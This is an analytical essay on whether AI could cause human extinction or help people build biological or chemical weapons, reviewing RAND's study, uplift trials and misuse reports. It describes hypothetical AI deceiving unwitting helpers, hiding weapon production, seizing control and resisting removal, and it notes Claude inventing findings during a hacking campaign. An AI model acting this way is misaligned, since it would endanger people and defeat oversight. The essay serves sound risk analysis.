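Vermeer's team considered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thinks engineered pathogens could probably kill more than 99.99% of the people they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them separately. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the team's report at length, the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule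 it out.

Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could disprove the team's hypothesis, but says AI's role is unclear. Timothy B. Lee's objection to the idea that an AI could raise an army in secret seems even stronger here, because an industry large enough to make these gases would be harder to hide.

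An attacker could also combine methods. A disease would not have to be so lethal if something else killed the survivors, and a small population might not live through the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, says that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

The findings cast doubt on the hypothesis. The team dismissed one route, left another open and found that a third would be physically sufficient. The hypothesis is also hard to interpret because it concerns a "conclusive" threat, and researchers could find a scenario quite alarming without considering it conclusive.

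### Four requirements

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked even one of these would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly create one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. The requirements have different implications for each of the three claims about human involvement.

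| What the AI would need | Must a person mean the harm? (intent claim) | Must a person do physical work? (hands claim) | Earlier choices that might make it possible (upstream claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objective of extinction | No, the objective can be the AI's own | No | Building or instructing an AI that ends up with this aim |
| Control of physical systems | No | Only where machines can't do the work | Connecting the systems, or protecting them badly |
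| Persuasion and concealment | No, it can deceive its helpers | Yes, if it has no machines to use instead | Letting the AI deal with people unsupervised |
| Operation without people | No | No, machines must replace them | Automating power, repairs and manufacturing |

The requirement for an objective is the easiest to misread. The report concludes that extinction by any of the three routes would be implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The actor could be an AI whose developers didn't want extinction, so neither remark shows that a person must intend the harm.

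Extinction may also not require anything to want it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI can behave catastrophically without malevolence, for example because more resources or more freedom of action would help it achieve some other goal. The RAND team thinks nobody could release enough greenhouse gas unintentionally, because it would involve hiding the work from human observers. An AI that hid the work would expect people to object, but it could expect that without wanting them dead. It would have the same reason to hide the plants if it wanted them for another purpose and was indifferent to the climate. The claim that something must want extinction is more convincing for a pandemic, because something would have to go after the survivors.

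The report says that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to spread a pathogen. The claim that an AI needs human hands may therefore hold only until such robots are common. RAND has warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries. The human choice that makes a catastrophe possible could then be as ordinary as buying robots for a warehouse.

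The study comes closest to the critics' position in its discussion of persuasion, where human help is a requirement, but the helpers don't have to be malicious. Most people who understood the plan would refuse, if only because it would kill them too, so the AI would probably have to rely on people who didn't know what they were helping with. How easily it could recruit them has to be judged from experiments and real cases. An AI with enough robots might not need to persuade anyone, but it would still need to hide.

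Even if an AI trying to kill everyone relied on human workers at first, it would have to manage without them by the end. As people died, the infrastructure that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down, according to the report, and the AI would still have survivors to find.

An AI might not need to survive without human maintainers to cause extinction with greenhouse gases. The Sociable doesn't include that ability when it lists the report's minimum requirements for this route. The omission makes sense because long-lived gases would keep heating the planet after the AI stopped working, but it is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's statement that every extinction project would need all four capabilities.

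### Taking control first

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory argues that the RAND team overlooked an easier way to the same result. It argues that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population.

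On this view, to take control, an AI would only need to show enough strength and remove enough of its opponents' ability to resist. It could manipulate people's beliefs so that they didn't resist, or steal money from banks and hire people for whatever work it needed. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed. A commenter defending the post adds that people would probably never regain control, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

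This makes RAND's requirements easier to meet. The AI would eventually need most of the same capabilities, but it wouldn't need them all at once while billions of free people were trying to stop it. After taking over, it would have little need to hide, and it could take its time building machines to replace its human workers. Isolated communities would also be less of an obstacle. One commenter objects that this unfairly changes the test, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques for killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study's scope, but Vermeer asks in his article whether AI could really kill off humans, and a slow method would still count.

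The Rotterdam example understates what a takeover requires. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb other cities, so the number of deaths in Rotterdam is a poor measure of the force involved. Germany then governed through soldiers, police and Dutch officials. An AI would need a similar workforce, made up of either many robots or many obedient people. Without the robots, it would need more help from people than a secret plot would. The occupation also ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. An AI would have no outside army to fear only once it controlled every country.

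Some of the people who obeyed would know what they were doing. The commenter who defends the post imagines an AI ordering part of the population to kill the rest, and points to historical genocides as evidence that this doesn't take advanced technology. People who obeyed such orders out of fear would intend to kill, so the intent claim would be literally true here. But in the ordinary usage Honoré describes, we would say that whoever coerced them caused the deaths.

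There is some evidence that people would struggle to regain control of an AI once they had lost it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three drastic measures against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and found that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. It considered only an AI that could already survive without human maintainers, and it left out more local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. Its findings make it plausible that such an AI would be hard to dislodge, but they don't come close to establishing that it would stay in power for billions of years.

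An AI could also take permanent control without causing human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might survive and even prosper but could never regain meaningful influence over the future. This could happen gradually, through delegation, with no violent takeover. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, whom The Debrief also quotes, sees AI's existential risk as people no longer engaging in meaningful human activity, which wouldn't require any deaths. The Observatory describes how an AI might take over, but not why everyone would then die. By adding "if desired", it acknowledges that the AI would also have to want this, which is RAND's requirement for an objective.

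The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. A commenter replies that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the post should have given an example of a strategy RAND had missed. Both points seem right. Three people's failure to find a convincing method is weak evidence that none exists, but we can't judge how likely an unknown method is just from the fact that one is possible. The Observatory concedes that its scenarios are speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove them.

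### When most people survive

RAND set an extremely high threshold for extinction. It would not have counted a disease that killed nearly 8 billion people and left 800,000 survivors. A disease that killed one person in a thousand would still be a catastrophe, with about 8 million deaths, and the AI would not have to spread it to any remote islands.

At that scale, the AI doesn't need to aim for extinction, or even want to kill anybody. The report describes three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons: a government could build it into the decision process, it could mislead the people who make the decision, or it could gain unauthorised control. According to the Observatory, the report treats the last two as serious risks that are less than existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A government that gave an AI a role in these decisions might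 have purely defensive motives.

The AI would also no longer need to be able to carry on without people, since billions of them would be left. Even if it destroyed its own data centre, it would still have caused the deaths. Concealment would need to last only until the damage was done. An AI would not have to persuade a malicious person who asked for its help, but a misaligned AI without robots or useful network access would still have to find people to help it.

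The remaining requirement, control of physical systems, also becomes much easier to meet. Something must still spread the disease, launch the missile or cut the power, but control of one poorly protected system might be enough, or a person could do the physical work instead. RAND's conclusion that extinction requires an actor who is seeking it doesn't support the claim that AI-enabled catastrophes require misuse, because it concerns a much larger disaster and allows the actor to be a machine.

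Other RAND researchers have imagined severe harm from AI without giving it such an objective. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour exercise that they ran four times with different participants, who played senior American security officials. The players first had to respond to a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the game, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives, which had spread through the world's networks and taken control of some robots and infrastructure.

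The designers wrote this attack into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that AI agents could carry one out. It does show how much people's response might depend on whom they blame, because participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents had spread this far.

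Most of Vermeer's recommendations in Scientific American would reduce the danger from terrorists and reckless governments as well as from AI. They include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. He also supports AI safety research, and argues that it is worthwhile even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because the same precautions would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

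But he opposes shutting down AI development. He argues that a shutdown would make sense only if people didn't care much about AI's benefits, and that they shouldn't give up those benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. However, someone could care a great deal about the benefits and still think the risk outweighs them. Whether it does depends partly on how likely extinction is, which Vermeer's team did not try to estimate.

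## How much does AI help people who want to make biological or chemical weapons?

Someone who wants to start a pandemic already has the objective that a hostile AI would need and can do the physical work, but usually lacks the skill. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will make up for this lack of expertise. In a passage that Transformer reprints, he warns that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

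Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means available. In a typical study, they give two groups the same task, let one use only the internet and the other use AI as well, and compare the results.

The answer depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. The AI developer Reflection compared a pre-launch version of its model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing rival, rather than with a search engine. It did so to help judge how much extra risk releasing Beam would create, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This is useful to know before a release, but if every developer compares its new model with the previous one, each step could look small while the total help available to an attacker becomes large.

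### Exams, plans and laboratory benches

How much AI helps also depends on the task. In studies, it has helped people much more with answering questions and writing workable plans than with carrying out the work in a laboratory.

The easiest way to test how much AI could help is to use exam questions. The non-profit SecureBio wrote 322 about troubleshooting virus experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while recent large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) scored 55 to 61% on their own. Novices who used LLMs scored 28%, which is above the experts' average but only about half what the models scored alone. Some of that gap may be because the novices had older models, but it looks as if they also missed out on a lot of help by asking the wrong things or not recognising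 a good answer. A model's exam score is therefore a poor guide to what a beginner can do with it.

The novices' score comes from a February 2026 study by Calvin Zhang, then at the company Scale AI, and his colleagues. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, and those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay, points out that accuracy went from about 5% to about 17%, so most answers were still wrong. (Dividing those two figures gives 3.4. The 4.16 presumably comes from the team's statistical model.)

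The clearest result on planning is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. Non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus from genetic material. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been one success for every four failures. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high and still a large effect. AISI also tested some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its scoring,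 but the 4.7 figure doesn't measure whether non-experts could carry out the instructions they wrote.

Earlier planning studies had found less uplift or could not measure it. In 2023 Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour about how to cause a pandemic. They concluded that chatbots could make dangerous knowledge much easier to reach, but they had no comparison group with a search engine. RAND's 2024 red-team study, in which small teams played the attackers, included such a group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists 15 teams in the RAND study and no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 64% of the time). The models in both studies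 are now several generations old.

### What instructions leave out

The main reason to expect that a good plan may not produce a successful experiment is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques were published long ago, but biologists learn to carry them out much as plumbers or surgeons learn their trades, by failing repeatedly beside someone who already knows how. Even transferring a small amount of liquid between containers depends on speed, angle, temperature and feel, and a student may need more than 50 tries to get it right. If the real obstacle is a lack of tacit knowledge, an AI that supplies more text gives attackers something they could already find.

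But Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology has made tacit knowledge less of a barrier to biological weapons. This seems plausible, since a video may easily show a movement that is hard to describe in words.

"Tacit knowledge" also covers at least two abilities that AI might affect differently: having steady, practised hands, and working out why an experiment failed and what to change. Hindustan Times describes the second as an essential skill that can't be learned from a textbook alone. An experienced colleague can often put this skill into words when shown a failure, so a model might be able to as well. AISI reports that the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at giving troubleshooting support, but adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory. Only laboratory tests can show whether any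 of this is enough to get a beginner through the work.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to measure how much AI helps novices in biology. The non-profit Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

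Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together represented making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instructions beyond a statement of the goal, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

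Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### Nine finishers

Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, so AI appeared to make people slightly less likely to finish. Two more finishers in the AI group would have reversed this, raising its rate to six out of 77, or 7.8%, and the ratio to about 1.2. The trial's paper, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

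The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more people to finish, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI (roughly 14 people) and 40.4% with it (roughly 31). Experts and experienced forecasters, whom the team surveyed separately, expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

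The result is strong evidence against the effect the planners had in mind, in which four in ten beginners complete the whole sequence with AI, but only weak evidence against a doubling. People who cite the trial as proof that chatbots don't help would-be attackers are drawing far too strong a conclusion, because only nine participants finished.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. (The interval's upper limit matches the one above by coincidence.) This analysis deserves less weight than the measure they fixed beforehand, since they turned to it only after seeing how few people had finished.

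Other results point the same way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people were counted at each step, so a few able participants could put their group ahead at many of them.

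Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a 1.4-fold gain would matter little, because building a weapon takes many steps in sequence. Seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall, and help with some of the steps leaves the total very low. The arithmetic is right, but gains at several steps also multiply. If AI raised the chance at every step from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 8.2%, about ten times as high. The same help with just one step would raise it only to 1.1%. The effect of AI therefore depends heavily on whether it helps a little at every step or a lot at one step.

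Neither calculation should be taken literally, because people can repeat a failed step, and someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next. In the trial, the gains did not multiply like this. The same statistical model estimated a gain of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, less than its estimate for a single typical task.

The risk also depends on how many people try. If AI raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 2.5 in 1,000, ten attackers making one attempt each would probably still all fail, but ten thousand would be expected to succeed about 25 times instead of 10.

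### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The obvious explanation for why so few people finished is that they lacked tacit knowledge, and the participants' opinions fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

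However, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, even though experts had expected this to be hard because it takes sterile technique and a trained eye. Far more participants failed at assembling DNA. The first step in that task is to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them, which people can do entirely on a computer.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so clumsy bench work seemed to be the problem. But many of the 56 had requested a whole assortment that happened to include the right materials, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 of the 77 began their last attempt with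 a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the success rate that the old count implied.

The models often gave these people wrong advice, and beginners are poorly placed to notice such mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Newer models may therefore help more. Practice at the bench takes time whatever the software, but developers can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and that they handle badly worded questions better. The 41% is probably too high as a forecast for everyone else, though. The 29 people with a workable plan may have been more careful than the others, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would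 have failed at the bench anyway. DNA assembly was also only one of the three core tasks.

Participants in the trial had an easier task than real attackers in some ways and a harder one in others. They were given a laboratory, materials and safety training, did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project, and never had to hide. But they had only eight weeks, received only four hours of training in using AI, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined group could take years and recruit someone who knows the work.

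The trial is relevant to misaligned AI as well as to misuse. A beginner who follows a chatbot's directions step by step is in much the same position as an unwitting helper hired by an AI. If most beginners fail even when they want to succeed and can ask the AI anything, an AI that needed complicated laboratory work would probably have to find skilled helpers, who would be better able to notice what they were making.

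### The trials that nobody has run yet

Models have changed a good deal since August 2025, so repeating the trial would be very informative. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a randomised laboratory trial with that year's models. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems and had a researcher among the original trial's senior authors, such trials are rare because too few people can organise them, not because of a lack of money. Setting up the original trial took four people more than a year.

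The other laboratory studies are very small. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gave complete beginners either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024. This seems to be the ten-person pilot that *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists as tending to favour the AI group but too small to be conclusive. That paper also lists an eight-person laboratory test by Anthropic, which found no evidence of uplift.

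Transformer quotes a finding from AISI's own laboratory research that, with help, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (hands-on work with liquids and living material). Without a comparison group, we can't tell from this finding how much AI contributed to their success. Some of the internet group in Active Site's trial also succeeded. AISI says in its report that it hopes to publish more of its laboratory results.

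Reflection's published trial of Beam covered only planning. Assessors marked each plan against a list of 14 things it should contain. Reflection says the study was small and its results were not statistically significant. It also says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

| What people had to do | Study | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and do tasks on a computer | Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate |
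| Plan an attack | RAND's 2024 red-team study | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| Write a protocol | AISI | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one |
| Work in a laboratory | Anthropic's test | 8 people | No evidence of uplift |
| Work in a laboratory | The 2025 pilot | 10 beginners | Leaned towards AI, but far too small |
| Work in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |

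Almost all of this evidence is about biology, and there is much less on chemical weapons. AISI finds that models passed its expert baseline more recently for chemistry questions than for biology questions. Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, but that trial mixed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. There seems to be no chemical counterpart to the Active Site trial, so the biology numbers may not apply to chemical weapons.

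### What the developers decided

AI companies can't wait for an eight-week trial each time they finish a model, so they judge it from quicker tests. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known kind of threat. OpenAI did this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its 2026 system cards, which describe its tests of each new model, Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

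These ratings are consistent with a trial that found no significant effect, because the two have different burdens of proof. Hong and colleagues tested whether the data showed that AI helped, while the companies considered whether they could rule out that it did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided in 2025 that they no longer could, Hindustan Times reports. The trial wouldn't have let them rule it out either, because its interval extends to 2.62.

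The kind of test also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a controlled trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on written work as people without it. Active Site's participants had access to models from the same Opus 4 series but showed no detectable advantage in finishing the laboratory work. A company that relies on written tests will therefore tend to be more alarmed than one that waits for laboratory results. Relying on written tests may be the right policy, because laboratory results arrive late and a wrong guess could do great harm.

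The companies produce all of these ratings themselves. They choose the tests, run or commission them, and decide what result counts as crossing the line. They have incentives in both directions, since a high rating obliges a company to pay for safeguards but also advertises how capable its model is. AISI's tests are a useful check because a government body runs them, but AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret, so outsiders can't repeat them. Active Site's trial also had ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

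The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is perhaps the closest thing to a consensus. Hong and colleagues cite the experts' concern that LLMs could spread dangerous laboratory skills, and their admission that researchers have hardly studied whether high benchmark scores carry over to work in a physical laboratory.

### Chatbots and design tools

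The discussion so far has covered LLMs and people with little skill. In 2023, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that AI creates two kinds of risk. LLMs could help more people do what experts can already do, while biological design tools, which are AI models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, could help experts make something worse than anything that exists. Anthropic's two thresholds roughly follow the same division.

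An early warning that AI could help design chemical weapons came in 2022, when Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, set a model that normally avoids toxic molecules to look for them instead. Within six hours it had proposed about 40,000 candidates that the software scored as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The team made none of them. Predicting that a molecule is toxic does not show that anybody could produce, store or use it, so the exercise is best read as evidence only that AI can suggest candidates.

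By 2026, a team led by Brian Hie at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor* (2026) reports that 16 of the 302 designs the team tested worked. The team had kept viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of the training data.

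*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) disputes how new these viruses are, because the designs relied heavily on close relatives in the training data. It compares the achievement to training a model on many copies of one famous poem, giving it the opening line and praising it for a slightly garbled version. If that is right, the work shows that AI can vary a virus well represented in its training data, but not that it can invent one. Skilled people also still had to select the designs, build them and find the one in nineteen that worked.

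For this reason tacit knowledge offers less protection against design tools than against chatbots. A beginner who obtained a dangerous design would still have to do the kind of lab work that most of Active Site's participants failed at, but a trained team has already learned how. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that people with some university biology may also gain more from LLMs than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Active Site's trial found no sign of this for the cell-growing task, but all of its participants were beginners or close to it. A trial of novices can show very little about how much AI would help a state laboratory or a disaffected expert.

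The distinction between the two kinds of tool may also not last. A design tool can be quite small and cheap to train, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) notes, and some developers limit misuse by keeping part of their method or data private. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio introduced a test of whether ordinary AI coding agents can rebuild such tools from published descriptions. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that success would undermine restrictions on who may use the originals. Someone with access to a general-purpose agent could then also obtain a specialist's design tool, although they would still have to make whatever it designed, by hand or through an automated laboratory.

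## Who has tried to cause mass harm, and what has AI added so far?

The record of real attempts is the evidence for how many people would choose to cause mass harm and what usually stops those who try. Laboratory trials can't show this, because they test what volunteers can do when assigned a task. For biological weapons, the record is very short. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known efforts by anyone other than a government to make and spread them in airborne form. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made one in the 1990s. In the other, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001.

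### A rich cult and a lone scientist

Aum had most of what terrorist groups usually lack. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, describes impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, and Bleek finds that repeated failures did not deter the cult. Yet Aum never made a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people. It got further with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had wanted to kill far more.

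Rosenau attributes Aum's failure with biological weapons partly to the difficulty of the work and partly to the cult's paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere, in which people tend to judge scientific questions badly. If this is true in general, the people who most want to cause mass death are worse than average at doing it, but that is a large conclusion to draw from one cult. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls Aum a key data point because there are so few others.

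A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later interviewed former leaders of the cult. CNAS (2011), the Washington think tank that published the study, quotes a columnist's summary that the world is playing Russian roulette and "some chambers are loaded". Aum is a fair illustration, because the same people, with the same money and in the same years, failed with one kind of weapon but killed people with another.

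The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's institute for infectious diseases, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. He had the training and the laboratory that Aum's members lacked, but he sent a few letters to particular offices, which suggests that, unlike them, he was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

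No court tested that conclusion. Ivins died in an apparent suicide in July 2008 as investigators closed in on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The official account also rests on other evidence, so this finding doesn't clear him, but it leaves some doubt about who had the skill.

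If the official account is right, Aum wanted to cause mass deaths but lacked the ability, while Ivins had the ability but apparently did not want deaths on that scale. Few people or groups outside government have had both the intent and the ability, but some governments have. Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse of its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Governments have reasons not to use such weapons, including fear of retaliation, that would not deter a cult expecting the end of the world.

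### How much of the work did the AI do?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

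People chose the targets, built the system that ran the agents, misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next stage.

It is unclear what the 80 to 90% figure measures. Anthropic inferred it from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, which show how active the AI was but not how much the result depended on it. A gang leader who picks the bank and approves the plan may put in a tiny share of the hours, but the robbery wouldn't happen without him. So even if the figure is exactly right, the campaign is still a clear case of people intending harm.

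Outsiders accept Anthropic's account to very different degrees. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes three academics:

- Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, calls the attacks themselves trivial but thinks it new, and frightening, that an AI largely ran them.
- Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds many of the details plausible and the autonomy probably overstated.
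- Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen sees a hybrid operation under human direction, and thinks existing automation could have achieved similar efficiency.

Security researchers were often harsher. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card calls the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complains that Anthropic published none of the digital traces that would let others look for the same attackers. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

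Beaumont's complaint is hard to answer, because without those traces outsiders could not check the percentage or the link to China. The complaints about motive are weaker. A company can profit from a true claim, and a pure advertisement would probably have left out Anthropic's admission that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check everything.

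The group stole data, and the AI probably let it attack more organisations at once and faster. It is unclear whether the AI got the group into any organisation it could not have entered otherwise, since a well-resourced state group can hire good hackers.

One of the doubts has aged badly. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises experts who thought that AI agents could not yet perform tasks with many steps without human input. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber operations it described, and that the methods of GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. (Intrusions that no person ordered are a separate matter.)

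### Extortion and fraud

AI seems to have let some ordinary criminals commit crimes they lacked the skills for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large-scale extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). He could hardly have written the ransomware without AI, though he might have bought something similar from another criminal.

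The company's 2026 report includes breaches by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials for more than 40 organisations' systems in about 34 hours. At an airline, the attackers reached records on tens of millions of passengers. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes. Only the charger claim involves control of physical equipment, and the attackers had a reason to exaggerate it because they were trying to extort money.

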